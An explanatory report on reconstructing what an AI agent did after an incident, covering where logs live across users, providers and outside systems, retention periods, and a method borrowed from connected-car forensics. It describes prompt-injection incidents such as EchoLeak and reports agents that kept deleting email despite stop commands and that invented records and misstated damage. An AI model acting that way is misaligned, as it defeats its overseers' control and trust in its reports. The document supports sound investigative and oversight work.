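# Reconstructing What an AI Agent Did After an Incident: User-Side Records, Provider-Held Logs and the Limits of the Connected-Car Model

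## Where an agent's actions are recorded

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again, until it requests no further action. People use agents to write code, answer customers, buy things and manage files, often with access to real accounts and machines. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as any event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. One of its examples is an agent that leaks private data after a prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page or email to divert the agent from its task.

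An agent's actions are difficult to reconstruct because usually no single party holds the whole record. The provider is the company that runs the model on its servers. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and gives it access to tools and data. The harness is the software that assembles the model's input, carries out its requests and usually saves a transcript, the ordered record of one session. Investigators of connected cars already face a similar problem, with records split between the driver's phone and the manufacturer's servers.

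### One action, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small job through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on a user's own computer. The user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

That request begins on the user's machine, so the harness can save it before anything leaves the machine. Some agents receive requests through a messaging service instead, and the messaging company may then also hold a copy. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines one such agent, OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that accepts requests over Telegram, WhatsApp and other channels.

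The user's message is only a small part of what the model receives. Codex precedes it with definitions of the available tools, standing instructions, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and the current working directory. Codex sends all this to OpenAI's server, which arranges the parts into the final prompt and controls the content of the system message. The harness can therefore log what it sent, but only the provider can log exactly what the model read, and often nobody does. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw does not store the assembled input, so an investigator has to approximate it from configuration and memory files that may have changed since. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks AI evidence by how fast it disappears and puts the assembled input second, after the working memory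 of the chips that run the model.

The model's response comes back over the network, so both the user and the provider can record it. In Bolin's example, the response contains some reasoning and a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command. In this case, the command prints the README file. The tool call arrives in full, with its arguments and an identifier. The provider decides how complete the user's copy of the reasoning is, and here it consists of a short summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

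The model cannot run the command itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a request, and either the customer's code or the provider's servers carry out the operation. In the README case, the harness runs the command on the user's computer, where the harness and the operating system can both record the execution. The provider's log at this point holds a request to read a file, which is not evidence that the file was read. By contrast, Anthropic itself runs its web search, web fetch and code execution tools, and the customer learns from the response what ran and what came back.

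Next the harness attaches the command's output to the call's identifier and sends it to the provider. That output is all the provider learns about what happened on the user's computer. If the harness cut the output short, or someone altered it on the way, the provider's log will contain the shortened or altered version.

The loop then starts again, and the new input repeats everything that came before it, with the tool call and its result added at the end. One request from late in a session, if anyone kept it, can therefore give an investigator nearly the whole session up to that point. But when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list that includes an encrypted item, and later requests contain that list instead of the original text.

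### The three places where traces lie

The user's side covers every device, server and account that the user or operator controls. These hold transcripts, settings and the agent's saved memory, as well as the ordinary traces left on any computer. The provider's servers may hold the model's inputs and outputs, and sometimes much more. The outside systems on which the agent acted, such as a mail server, a shop, a bank or somebody else's database, can also hold records. Sending an email or placing an order leaves a record in these outside systems, but reading a README file does not.

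Records in outside systems are valuable because neither the agent nor its provider wrote them. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to know the state of a tool before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. They also point out that browser snapshots may not reveal whether the user or the agent accepted a site's data policy in an earlier session, and the agent's own log may not either. But an agent commonly works with its user's credentials, so even a bank's log may show a payment from the account without showing whether a person or a program made it.

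Who can access a record matters as much as where it is stored. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial advice firm whose assistant, built on another company's model, steers clients toward a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can collect prompts, logs, stored documents and tool calls, but not the model (grey-box access). The provider has the model and its training data (white-box access). A regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over (black-box access). The shortest-lived evidence survives only if someone turned on logging before the incident, and the most durable evidence, which is often also the most informative, stays with the provider. As a result, the party that first suffers the harm often has difficulty explaining it.

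### How the split shifts with the deployment

| Deployment | Who runs the loop | Where the tools run | Who can hold the model's inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app with agent features | Provider | Mostly the provider's servers | Provider; the app may keep a copy of the conversation |
| Coding agent on a laptop | User | Mostly the laptop | User and provider |
| Company's agent on a provider's programming interface | Operator | Mostly the operator's systems | Provider; operator, if its developers log them |
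| Agent on the provider's own hosting | Provider | Provider's or operator's systems | Provider; operator can fetch a copy |
| Model rented through a cloud company | User or operator | Mostly their own systems | Cloud company or model developer, depending on the product; customer, if it logs them |
| Open-weight model run locally | User or operator | Their own systems | User or operator only |

A chat app leaves the user with the fewest records of what an agent did. Ezell and colleagues note that Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, used its own browser rather than the user's, so the user's computer did not hold the browsing history that an examiner would normally look for. Gruber and Hilgert compared OpenClaw's traces with those that other researchers had found in ChatGPT's mobile app in 2024. The phone held messages, uploaded files and account details, but no reasoning and almost no record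 of actions. The app had no agent capabilities by Gruber and Hilgert's definition, so the comparison is only weak evidence of what a current one leaves behind.

A coding agent that runs on a laptop is probably the investigator's best case. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company's coding agent Claude Code runs locally, sends prompts and model outputs over the network, and keeps session transcripts on the disk in plain text, by default for 30 days. The user and Anthropic thus hold overlapping records of the same session. The web version runs in virtual machines that Anthropic manages, and the user's laptop does little more than display the session. An investigator therefore needs to know which version was used to know where to look for records.

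Companies that build their own agent on a provider's API have only the logs their developers thought to write. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent, produced a report containing false information. Its log included the user's question, the research plan, the links it had visited, and a line stating that a request to OpenAI had succeeded. The excerpt printed in the paper contains neither the text of that request nor the reply. From the log, the analyst could rule out an invention by the model and manipulated web pages, which left a poisoned document in the company's own knowledge base as the suspected cause. The log did not show which function call had brought the document in, so the analyst turned to the source code, where 1,518 candidate calls remained even after the log had helped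 to discard several hundred.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) calls an action covered if the log mentions it, and recoverable only if enough fields survive to reconstruct it. A log entry that notes a database call but omits the query and the data returned makes the call covered but not recoverable. A company may well believe that it logs everything its agent does, then find out after an incident that its logs list every action but lack the details needed to reconstruct any of them.

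When an agent runs on the provider's own hosting, the provider holds nearly all the records. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a service that keeps the conversation history, the state of the sandbox (the isolated environment where the agent's commands run) and the outputs on the company's servers until the customer deletes them. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the session as an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, from which a whole run can be reconstructed. This is a better record than many operators would build for themselves, but the customer's power to delete it is a hazard when the customer is under investigation. In a mixed arrangement described in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic runs the agent loop while the tools run on the customer's infrastructure, so the customer holds evidence of the effects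 and Anthropic holds evidence of the decisions.

Renting a model through a cloud company can change who the provider is. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the models, and AWS's *Data retention* states that it does not share customers' content with the models' developers, so Anthropic is the wrong company to ask for Bedrock prompts. AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 family and keeps none for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. AWS customers can also buy Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, for which Anthropic runs the models and processes the prompts while AWS handles identity and billing. The two products can look similar on an invoice. Bedrock customers can keep their own log of the time, the caller's identity, the model and the full request and response, but AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* states that this logging is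 off by default and misses calls made through one of the service's two entry points.

When someone runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on their own hardware, no provider log exists. Investigators cannot reliably tell from the harness whether this was the case. Bolin notes that users can point Codex at any server that implements the same interface, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness as independent of any particular model. Finding OpenAI's software on a seized laptop therefore does not show that OpenAI holds any record of what the agent did. Conversely, Claude Code by default sends Anthropic the host name of each site it is about to fetch for a safety check, even when another company runs the model.

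### What an investigation has to answer

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a security team investigating an incident. The team is trying to establish which documents the agent read, which messages it sent, under whose authority it acted and with what approvals, but the logs are incomplete and scattered across several systems. More generally, an investigator wants to know what the agent did, when, on whose instruction and with what information, and which version of which model was running.

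What an agent did and when are the easiest facts to establish, provided that the harness saved each tool call with its result and a timestamp. It is harder to establish who instructed the agent. OpenClaw can run scheduled tasks without a preceding user message, and it can start subagents, which are temporary helpers that take on part of a job. A subagent's transcript labels the main agent's instructions "user", so someone reading that file alone could blame a person for them. Gruber and Hilgert suggest sorting each action by whether the user asked for it directly, the agent derived it from an ambiguous request, the agent started it unprompted, or the evidence is inconclusive.

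The information available to the agent matters because the same request can lead to different actions as the agent's memory and files change. The model version matters for a similar reason, and user-side records are weak evidence of it. A transcript may name the model, but the provider can update or withdraw the model under that name. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that the field lacks "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, settings and stored documents that produced it. Someone who runs an open-weight model locally can at least preserve the model file.

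### What happened, and why

Gruber and Hilgert separate the factual record of an agent's actions from any explanation of them. The distinction is worth keeping because the evidence for the two differs so much in quality. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, illustrates this. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues observe that the public advisories describe this sequence but omit the information needed to explain it. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have recognised them and complied anyway. Determining which happened would require detailed activity logs and the model's reasoning traces, the text it produced before it acted.

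Even records of the model's reasoning might not settle why an agent acted. Many providers release only summaries of that reasoning, and Gruber and Hilgert cite studies in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers. Running the agent again might not settle the question either. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated identical actions under fixed conditions, OpenClaw did not leave identical traces. Asked to set a reminder, it could create a scheduled job or edit a file of recurring tasks. A tool call with a matching result, together with a matching entry in an outside system, can establish that an agent sent a message, but a report should grade any claim about why the agent sent it as an inference.

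Both kinds of finding depend on evidence that nobody has altered since it was collected. Investigators check this with a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file's contents and that changes if even one character of the file changes. They compute and record the hash when they copy the file, then compute it again whenever somebody doubts the copy. The chain of custody is the record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did to it. Neither protects against changes made before collection, so if the owner of a plain-text transcript edits it before investigators copy it, the hash will still match.

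## How investigators reconstruct a connected car's use

A connected car sends data to its manufacturer over the mobile network. The owner can see some of that data in the manufacturer's app, which typically shows where the car is parked and how much fuel is left. Records of a single trip may therefore be in the car, on the owner's phone and on the manufacturer's servers. Vehicle forensics long concentrated on the car itself. Two studies led by researchers at Münster University of Applied Sciences in Germany examined the phone and the servers, and together they provide a method that investigators of AI agents could borrow.

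In *Grand Theft App*, Ebbers and Saatjohann (2021) examined ten apps from eight manufacturers: Audi, BMW, Ford, Mercedes, Opel, Seat, Tesla and Volkswagen. They wanted to know which of a driver's actions they could reconstruct from the traces an app leaves on a phone and the data a manufacturer provides when a customer requests it.

### A drive with a known history

The researchers first created their own evidence by pairing a phone with each car and working through a fixed list of nine actions, skipping any that the car or the app did not support. The actions were locking and unlocking the car, refuelling it, driving for at least ten minutes, starting a new navigation, sending a route from the phone to the car, saving the parking position with a photo, locating the car, moving it by remote control, and changing the heating from the app.

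Because they had done all this themselves, they knew what the records should contain. An investigator who arrives after a crime doesn't know what the driver did, so can't tell whether a missing refuelling stop means that the driver didn't refuel or that the app doesn't record refuelling. Only a test like this one can show which apps record it.

Next they copied the internal storage of an iPhone and an Android phone three times each: while the user was logged in, after the user had logged out, and after the app was uninstalled. On both phones, they had to get around built-in protections to reach the full storage. They calculated a hash of every copy, then searched the copies with free tools, mostly standard Linux commands and a database browser.

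In the fourth stage, each car's owner sent the manufacturer a data-access request under two articles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and Article 20 gives them a right to receive data they have provided in a machine-readable format. Finally, the researchers compared the phone's traces with the manufacturer's reply.

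### What the phones held and what the manufacturers sent

| App | Main traces on the phone | Manufacturer's reply |
|---|---|---|
| myAudi | Trips with addresses, refuelling; on Android also past locations and door locking | Customer and vehicle details; data from connected services only on a separate request |
| my BMW | Android: location and door status; iPhone: nothing relevant | Customer details, vehicles owned, dates of correspondence |
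| FordPass | iPhone: last position, fuel stops, parking photo; Android: account and vehicle details | Name and email address |
| Mercedes me Adapter | iPhone: full trip log; Android: encrypted databases, parking photo | Customer details only |
| myOpel | Account and vehicle details | Customer and vehicle details |
| OnStar Europe | Android: mileage and tyre pressure; iPhone: nothing relevant | Warnings sent, calls to advisers with the car's coordinates |
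| DriveMii and Seat Connect (both Seat) | Navigation entries without times; account and vehicle details | Customer details and a log of each access to the vehicle |
| Tesla | Last location and vehicle status; on Android also speed and gear | Detailed driving data for six days |
| We Connect Go (Volkswagen) | Trips, fuel stops and parking positions | Customer and vehicle details; categories of other data, without the data |

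The same app could leave very different evidence on an iPhone and an Android phone. On the iPhone, the Mercedes app stored the car's position every ten seconds during a trip, in a database that the researchers could open. The Android version had databases of the same name, but they were encrypted and the researchers could not read them. The effects of logging out also varied by app and phone. Logging out wiped the trip log from Audi's app on the iPhone but not on Android. It wiped the main database of Volkswagen's app on both phones, while the car's last known location remained in Tesla's app on both. Uninstalling removed the app's data in every case, so a suspect or a careless examiner could destroy much of the evidence on a phone in a few seconds.

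How much a phone held depended largely on how the car's data reached it. The Mercedes and Volkswagen test cars had no suitable connection of their own, so they used an adapter that plugged into the diagnostic socket and sent data to the phone over Bluetooth. In this setup, the phone was the main store and held the most data. Cars with their own mobile connection sent their data to the manufacturer, and the phone kept copies only of what the user had opened in the app. A trip missing from such a phone may mean only that nobody viewed it in the app. Ebbers and Saatjohann did not measure how long these cached copies last.

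Tesla's reply was by far the most detailed. It included tables of up to 229 columns, with readings taken up to ten times a second, including the position of the accelerator pedal, the angle of the steering wheel and whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. The researchers judged that almost any action performed with the car could be reconstructed from such data, but the tables covered only six days. Tesla did not explain why it had chosen those days or why the number of columns varied, so an owner whose accident happened on another day could not have known whether a record of it had ever existed.

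Mercedes returned the customer's details and the times when the customer had agreed to its terms, but nothing about the car. Ford replied that the linked car, a 2013 Kuga, had no internet connection and so sent it no data. Audi and Volkswagen described kinds of data they collected, including location data, but did not provide the data itself. To get it, the owner would have had to ask again, in Volkswagen's case by filling in a form.

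OnStar, a connected-car service for Opel's cars, gave an owner who requested data a log of calls between the car and OnStar's advisers, with the car's coordinates. The log included calls from before that person owned the car. Ebbers and Saatjohann call this a serious privacy violation. An investigator using such a log could also easily attribute a previous owner's calls to the current one.

A manufacturer's short reply is poor evidence that it holds little data. Ebbers and Saatjohann concluded from the short replies that the detailed data stayed in the car and that most manufacturers had no direct access to it. Their own test of Audi's app is evidence against this. After they deleted the app, reinstalled it and logged in again, the trips and refuelling stops came back from Audi's servers, so Audi held records it had only hinted at in its reply. A leak in late 2024 also showed how much a manufacturer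 can hold. According to Techzine's *Volkswagen data breach highlights major privacy risks*, it exposed data that Volkswagen Group's software company held on 800,000 electric cars, including precise locations for 460,000 of them. Unlike the Münster test car, those cars had their own connections, so the leak does not show that Volkswagen withheld the test car's locations in 2020.

The study is weakest in its last stage. The paper lists the types of data each source contained but does not work through a single drive to show how many of the nine actions the combined records recovered. It establishes that the sources complement each other, but not how complete a reconstruction they would allow.

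### Fetching the data with the account holder's login

Even with a warrant, police may wait a long time for a manufacturer to cooperate, and owners who request their data get whatever the company decides to include. In *Grand theft API*, Ebbers, Gense and colleagues (2024) therefore tried a more direct route, using the phone to reach the manufacturer's cloud. The app can fetch data from the manufacturer's servers, so an investigator who has the app's login can fetch it too.

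The app does this through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. When the user signs in, the manufacturer issues the app an access token, a string of characters that the app attaches to each request to prove it has permission. The token expires after a while, and the app uses a second, longer-lived string, the refresh token, to obtain a new one. The server checks the token but not the program that sends it, so another program can take the app's place. The researchers wrote one called gta.py, which can use tokens taken from a phone or sign in with the username and password to obtain its own.

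They found no public documentation for these interfaces, so they had to work out how each app communicates with its server. They modified an Android phone to route the app's encrypted traffic through a computer they controlled, which required bypassing two common defences, a check for modified phones and a rule that the app trusts only certain servers. They then used every feature of the app and read the resulting requests. They also found BMW's tokens in plain text in a log file in the phone's storage. The other apps had encrypted or disguised their tokens, so an investigator would probably need the password for those apps.

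The researchers used advertising and hobbyists' projects to survey the apps of 23 manufacturers, then tested six makes with real cars: BMW, Dacia, Ford, Hyundai, Mercedes and Tesla. All six returned account details, a description of the car and its current status, and four returned its current location. They returned much less about past use. The survey had suggested that 15 of the 23 manufacturers offered trip data, four of them through a separate app. Of the six test cars, only the Hyundai returned any, and it gave the times, distances and speeds of journeys over three months but not the routes. The BMW, a hybrid, was more useful for showing where the car had been, because it returned the time and address of every charging session of its life.

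Requesting the data directly with gta.py is faster than waiting for the manufacturer, and the investigator can repeat the request as often as necessary. The raw responses also contain timestamps that the apps do not display. The documentation is the most useful gain for evidence, because it lets another examiner see exactly which request produced each response. For every request, gta.py logs the data requested, the server, the access details and the time, and it saves the response with a timestamp and a hash. Someone who files a data-access request instead receives a finished file and cannot see how an employee or a program selected its contents.

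A login gives access only to what the interface offers, though, so it does not replace the request. Tesla's reply in the earlier study contained pedal and steering data, while its API in the later study gave the car's current status but no trip history. BMW's reply contained no location data, but its API gave the car's current position and the address of every charging session. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different cars, but it is a good reason to use both routes. Ebbers and colleagues also note that the investigator still relies on the manufacturer to hand over the data unaltered, and a hash of the response cannot show whether it did.

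The researchers assume that investigators have lawful access to a suspect's phone and follow local law, but they do not work out what that law has to permit. For police, this is a large assumption. Permission to examine a phone may not extend to collecting data from a server in another country. Permission for a single search also does not obviously authorise the continuous access that refresh tokens make possible, which Ebbers and colleagues acknowledge amounts to surveillance of the vehicle. The login also gives investigators some control over the car. The researchers used gta.py to unlock the Tesla's doors and open its charging port, so an investigator could change the evidence. An owner who examines their own car with their own password avoids most of the legal difficulty but could still change the evidence too.

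### What later requests have returned

Researchers in the United States have since begun to compare manufacturers' replies by asking many owners to request their data and donate it. In *Investigating the Datafication of Your Car*, Gillespie and Wilson set out to collect at least one reply from every major manufacturer and published preliminary results from three. Three cars are too few to rank manufacturers, but they show how selective a reply can be.

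Hyundai's reply for a Genesis GV60 contained marketing information about the owner, including income, ethnicity and religion. It also listed failed remote commands to lock the doors or charge the car, with street addresses, but no successful ones. An investigator who mistook this list for a full log would conclude that every remote attempt to lock the car had failed. Toyota, which answered for a Subaru Solterra, acknowledged that it had collected more data but declined to produce it because doing so might compromise the privacy of other people who had driven or ridden in the car. Tesla again sent highly detailed driving data and all the requests made through the app, but no record of the car's location.

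Some owners do not get their car's logs. For *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 US drivers, 12 of them in Teslas, and only one had obtained her logs. She had not expected so much detail. The logs recorded when doors opened and closed, tyre pressures, and the car's speed second by second. Perry and Ammari attribute the others' failure to obtain logs to a rule that limited access to California residents. However, another Californian they interviewed, who also drove a Tesla, had no logs, so residence may not be the whole explanation.

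An owner who needs the data as evidence can also be refused it. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Ordonnance n° 136/2022* (2022) describes a complaint from an owner who wanted a full diagnostic report, including the readings a car saves when it detects a fault, for an expert assessment. The company replied within the legal limit of one month but refused, saying it could not share internal documents with third parties outside the brand.

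Access has become somewhat easier since the Münster requests of 2020. Ford (2024) told a US senator in a letter that it had begun processing requests for connected-car data from customers anywhere in the country. Volkswagen Group's *Privacy notice for the use of the EU Data Act Portal* gives 12 September 2025 as the opening date of a website through which Audi, Seat, Volkswagen and other brands provide vehicle data under a newer EU law. Requesting data can still be awkward. In 2025 Privacy4Cars, a company that sells privacy tools to the car industry, scored 49 brands on how they handle Californians' privacy choices online. Vehicle Remarketing's *Privacy4Cars Study Reveals How 49 Auto Brands Handle Consumer Data Rights* reports that only five had adopted at least 60% of the 12 good practices Privacy4Cars looked for. The scores cover the brands' websites and forms, not the data they send back.

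### Choosing sources and naming the driver

The Münster researchers could take their time because they knew what had happened and nobody was trying to destroy the evidence. A real investigator has to decide what to collect first. Mayer (2026), in *The Role of Vehicles in Digital Forensic Investigations*, draws on the research literature to propose a method for this, in which the investigator lists every possible source, including the car's own units, phones, cloud services and physical traces. Among the car's own units, event data recorders save a few seconds of driving data around a crash. Stabili, Valgimigli and Marchetti (2025), in *I know where you have been last summer*, extracted private information from a Mercedes entertainment and navigation unit.

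For each source, the investigator then notes how soon the data will disappear, how hard it is to reach, how trustworthy and relevant it is likely to be, and what legal and safety problems its collection would raise. Mayer writes the choice as an optimisation problem. The aim is to pick the set of sources that maximises

Σ wᵢ · I(dᵢ; e)

where I(dᵢ; e) is the information that data dᵢ should give about the incident e, and wᵢ is a weight that the investigator sets and has to justify. The choice is subject to four limits: on safety risk, on legal and privacy cost, on how much the act of copying changes the source, and on the time left before the data vanishes. Nobody can put exact numbers into this, and Mayer presents it as a way of making the trade-offs explicit. In practice, it means that a modest log that expires tomorrow should usually come before a rich one that will still exist next month.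 Mayer has not tested the procedure on completed cases, so the argument for it rests on the earlier studies it draws together.

Mayer is most useful on the question of who did something. A car may have several drivers, and its app may have several users. Mayer wants investigators to separate four findings: which device the evidence points to, which account, who was physically present, and who was driving. A Bluetooth record can show that somebody once paired a phone with the car, but not that the phone's owner was driving on a given night. Mayer also warns that the clocks in the car, the phone and the server may differ, so investigators have to work out the differences before putting the entries in order. If a recorder shows an acceleration that no car could achieve, either the record is wrong or the investigator has misread it.

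### The method in steps

The following steps combine the Münster procedure, the request logging from the 2024 study and Mayer's rules for choosing and attributing evidence. The Münster researchers tried their steps on cars, but using the combined steps on an AI agent is only a proposal.

1. **List the sources.** Write down every place that may hold a record of the agent's session, who controls it, when the record will expire and what authority you have to collect it. Start with whatever will disappear first.

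2. **Copy the user-side records.** Do this before anyone logs out, updates the software or uninstalls it. Hash each copy, and note the version of the harness, its settings and whether the user was logged in.

3. **Ask the provider for its records.** Do this early, since the reply may take weeks. Keep the exact wording of the request and the whole reply, including any mention of data that the provider holds but has not supplied.

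4. **Fetch what the account can reach.** Use the account holder's login only with their permission or other lawful authority. Log each request, and save and hash each raw response. Send only requests that read data, because a new message could set the agent working again.

5. **Run a test with known actions.** On a separate account, with the same version of the agent, carry out a fixed list of actions, such as reading a file, running a command, sending an email and deleting a file. Note the time of each. Copy the records with the user logged in, after logging out and after uninstalling. Repeat every action several times, since Gruber and Hilgert found that identical actions by OpenClaw could leave different traces.

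6. **Request the test account's data too.** Send the provider the same request as in step 3 and fetch the same data as in step 4. You know what the agent did on this account, so you can see what the provider's reply leaves out.

7. **Build one timeline.** Correct for differences between clocks. Mark entries that are copies of the same original, because a conversation that an app has downloaded from the provider does not independently confirm the provider's log.

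8. **Attribute each action in stages.** Establish separately which device and which account an action came from, whether the agent or a person carried it out, and who gave the instruction.

9. **Report the gaps and contradictions.** Treat a missing entry as evidence that the agent did not do something only if the test in step 5 produced such an entry every time and the real one could not yet have expired or been deleted.

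## Securing the records before they expire

A crashed car usually stands still while investigators decide what to copy, but an agent may still be running when somebody notices the harm, and shutting it down can destroy part of the record. AI Investigations' *First Hours* is a playbook for the first four hours, written for someone who may be working alone at night. It draws on public accounts of incidents, but its publisher says it is untested in practice. Where its advice can be checked against research on how agents store their data, most of it holds up.

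### Stopping the agent

The playbook's rule is to use the mildest measure that stops the harm. The mildest is to revoke the agent's access at the services it acts through, such as mail, cloud or payments. The agent keeps running with its memory intact, but its calls to them fail. The next measure is to disconnect the machine from the network. The third is to suspend the process (`kill -STOP` on Linux), which freezes the program without clearing its memory. The last resort is to kill the process or switch off the machine.

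Revoking an agent's access can erase evidence. The page that lists an account's permissions is good evidence of what the agent could reach, but a revoked permission may disappear from it, so investigators should save the page first. An agent left running after its access is revoked will keep reacting to failed calls and may fill its context until the harness replaces the older history with a summary, so it is sensible to suspend the process soon after revoking access. The login to the user's account with the AI provider should stay active until someone has exported the data.

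Disconnecting a laptop stops an agent that runs on it, but not one whose loop runs on the provider's servers. Revoking the agent's access to outside services works in both cases.

Killing the process destroys the context window, but the permanent loss is mainly the input as the harness assembled it and anything not yet saved. Gruber and Hilgert used files on the disk to recover OpenClaw's tool calls, results and any reasoning the provider had released. AI Investigations describes the context window as often the only record of why the agent acted, which is probably too strong for agents that save their sessions as they go.

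Restarting the agent can destroy more evidence than killing it, because OpenClaw deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old when it starts up. It also deletes them whenever someone changes the logging settings, so an operator who responds to an incident by turning on more detailed logging can wipe the logs of that incident. Those logs matter because a tool call that appears in them but not in the transcript suggests that someone edited the transcript. OpenClaw keeps them in the system's temporary folder. Debian 13, the version of Linux used in Gruber and Hilgert's experiments, holds that folder in memory by default, so switching off the machine also erases the logs.

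Claude Code carries a similar risk. Each time it starts, it deletes every transcript that has not changed for 30 days, according to brewpirate's *Cleanup & Retention*, an unofficial guide. Opening the program to look at an old session may therefore erase that session's transcript.

Deleting a chat or an account is an understandable reaction to a misbehaving agent, but it is one of the most harmful to an investigation. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that a deleted chat disappears from the account immediately and that support staff cannot restore it, although OpenAI may take up to 30 days to purge its own copy. The same period applies to deleted accounts. After a deletion, the investigator depends on the provider for the record.

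Telling the agent to stop is worth trying once, but it is not reliable. AI Investigations cites an OpenClaw agent that kept deleting its owner's email despite repeated commands to stop, until the owner killed the process at the machine. The playbook also advises against asking the agent why it acted, because the answer adds new and possibly false material to the session. In a case involving the coding service Replit, an agent invented records, said that it had "panicked" and wrongly claimed that the damage was irreversible.

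Stopping the main process may not stop everything it started. Investigators also need to look for scheduled tasks, subagents, cloud jobs and new accounts, and to record each one before disabling it.

### Copying the records

The contents of a live session come first. While the process is suspended, an investigator can photograph the screen, save the full terminal output and, with the right skills, copy the process's memory. AI Investigations advises against spending the first hour learning how to copy memory. The harness's files come next, which for OpenClaw are the hidden `.openclaw` folder in the user's home directory and the logs in the temporary folder. The copy should include files with "deleted" in their names, because OpenClaw renames deleted transcripts and leaves them on the disk.

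Investigators should record the harness's version and settings, the exact model name, and the server address the harness called. They should do this on the first day, because the model behind a name can change. They should also postpone any update to the harness, because a new version may store its files differently.

The next records to secure are those the account can export. Companies on Anthropic's Claude Enterprise plan can retrieve records of their staff's use through the Compliance API. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* recommends storing each record with its source, the query that produced it, the time and a hash. This closely resembles the request log that Ebbers and colleagues built for cars. The company's activity log also records each retrieval. Administrators should not change the retention setting during this work, because shortening it makes older content unavailable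 and lengthening it again does not bring that content back.

The playbook lists the services the agent used, anything it published, and the memories of the people involved last, but some of these need attention sooner. A sign-in log may expire within a week, and a notice to the provider takes only minutes to write, so a second person should start saving the log and writing the notice while the first copies files. The operator and any witnesses should each write down what they remember, separately and ideally before reading the agent's output.

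### How long the records last

A retention period can be a maximum or a minimum. OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse of its API, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a similar limit, with deletion "within 30 days". Both are maximums, so either company could delete a record on day 10 without breaking its policy. Under *Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days, because some misuse shows up only across many requests.

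Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about data retention for other Claude models. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for the Fable and Mythos models. An investigator whose agent used a different Claude model should request the logs quickly but not assume they exist.

The copies that last longest are often the least useful. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep consumers' chats for up to five years if they allow training on them, but in de-identified form. Google's *Gemini* lists 18 months as the default retention period for activity in the Gemini app. In the 2025 version of its privacy notice, Google stated that it kept chats selected for human review for up to three years, even after the user deleted them, but stored them separately from the user's account. Terms.Law,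 a legal information site, still listed the three-year period in September 2026. Either company might therefore hold the decisive conversation but be unable to find it from the user's name.

Records are more likely to survive if a safety system flagged the content. Anthropic keeps flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven. This helps when an agent has written malicious code, but probably not when it has deleted the wrong folder, because that session may contain nothing that looks like a breach of the usage policy. In 2025, Google Cloud said it logged prompts to Google's models only when its classifiers detected suspicious activity, and it exempted customers who paid by invoice. Most accidents on that service would therefore have left no prompt log with Google. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Google Cloud keeps prompts and responses for up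 to 30 days.

Business customers have more control over how long records are kept. According to OpenAI's listing in Slack's app directory, the shortest retention period a ChatGPT workspace can set is 90 days. Anthropic keeps Claude Enterprise chats indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit, which must be at least 30 days and runs from the last activity in the chat. Customers can also use the Compliance API to retrieve transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines. Anthropic keeps these transcripts for six years by default, but none are available from before the customer turned the service on.

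Sign-in logs can expire first. Robinson (2026), in *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny*, reports that Entra, Microsoft's identity service, keeps sign-in and audit logs for seven days on the free tier and 30 days on paid tiers, unless the customer sends them elsewhere. Microsoft is testing an Entra feature that gives agents such as Claude Code their own identities, so that a company can tell an agent's requests from its user's. But the logs show only sign-ins and administrative changes, which is much less than a full account of the agent's work.

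| Held by | Record | Normal period | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Saved ChatGPT chats | Until the user deletes them | OpenAI purges its copy within 30 days of deletion |
| OpenAI | Temporary ChatGPT chats | Up to 30 days | Saving one makes it a regular chat |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise chats | Set by the customer | Some unsaved files expire after 48 hours |
| OpenAI | API abuse logs | Up to 30 days | Longer for legal or safety reasons; normally no content under zero data retention |
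| OpenAI | Responses stored by the Responses API | At least 30 days by default | Developers can turn storage off |
| OpenAI | Hosted agents and conversations | Until the customer deletes them | Zero data retention does not apply |
| Anthropic | Consumer Claude chats | Until the user deletes them | Purged within 30 days of deletion; flagged content up to 2 years |
| Anthropic | Claude Code sessions on consumer plans | 30 days | 5 years if the user allows training |
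| Anthropic | API inputs and outputs, most models | Up to 30 days, possibly not at all | Flagged content up to 2 years |
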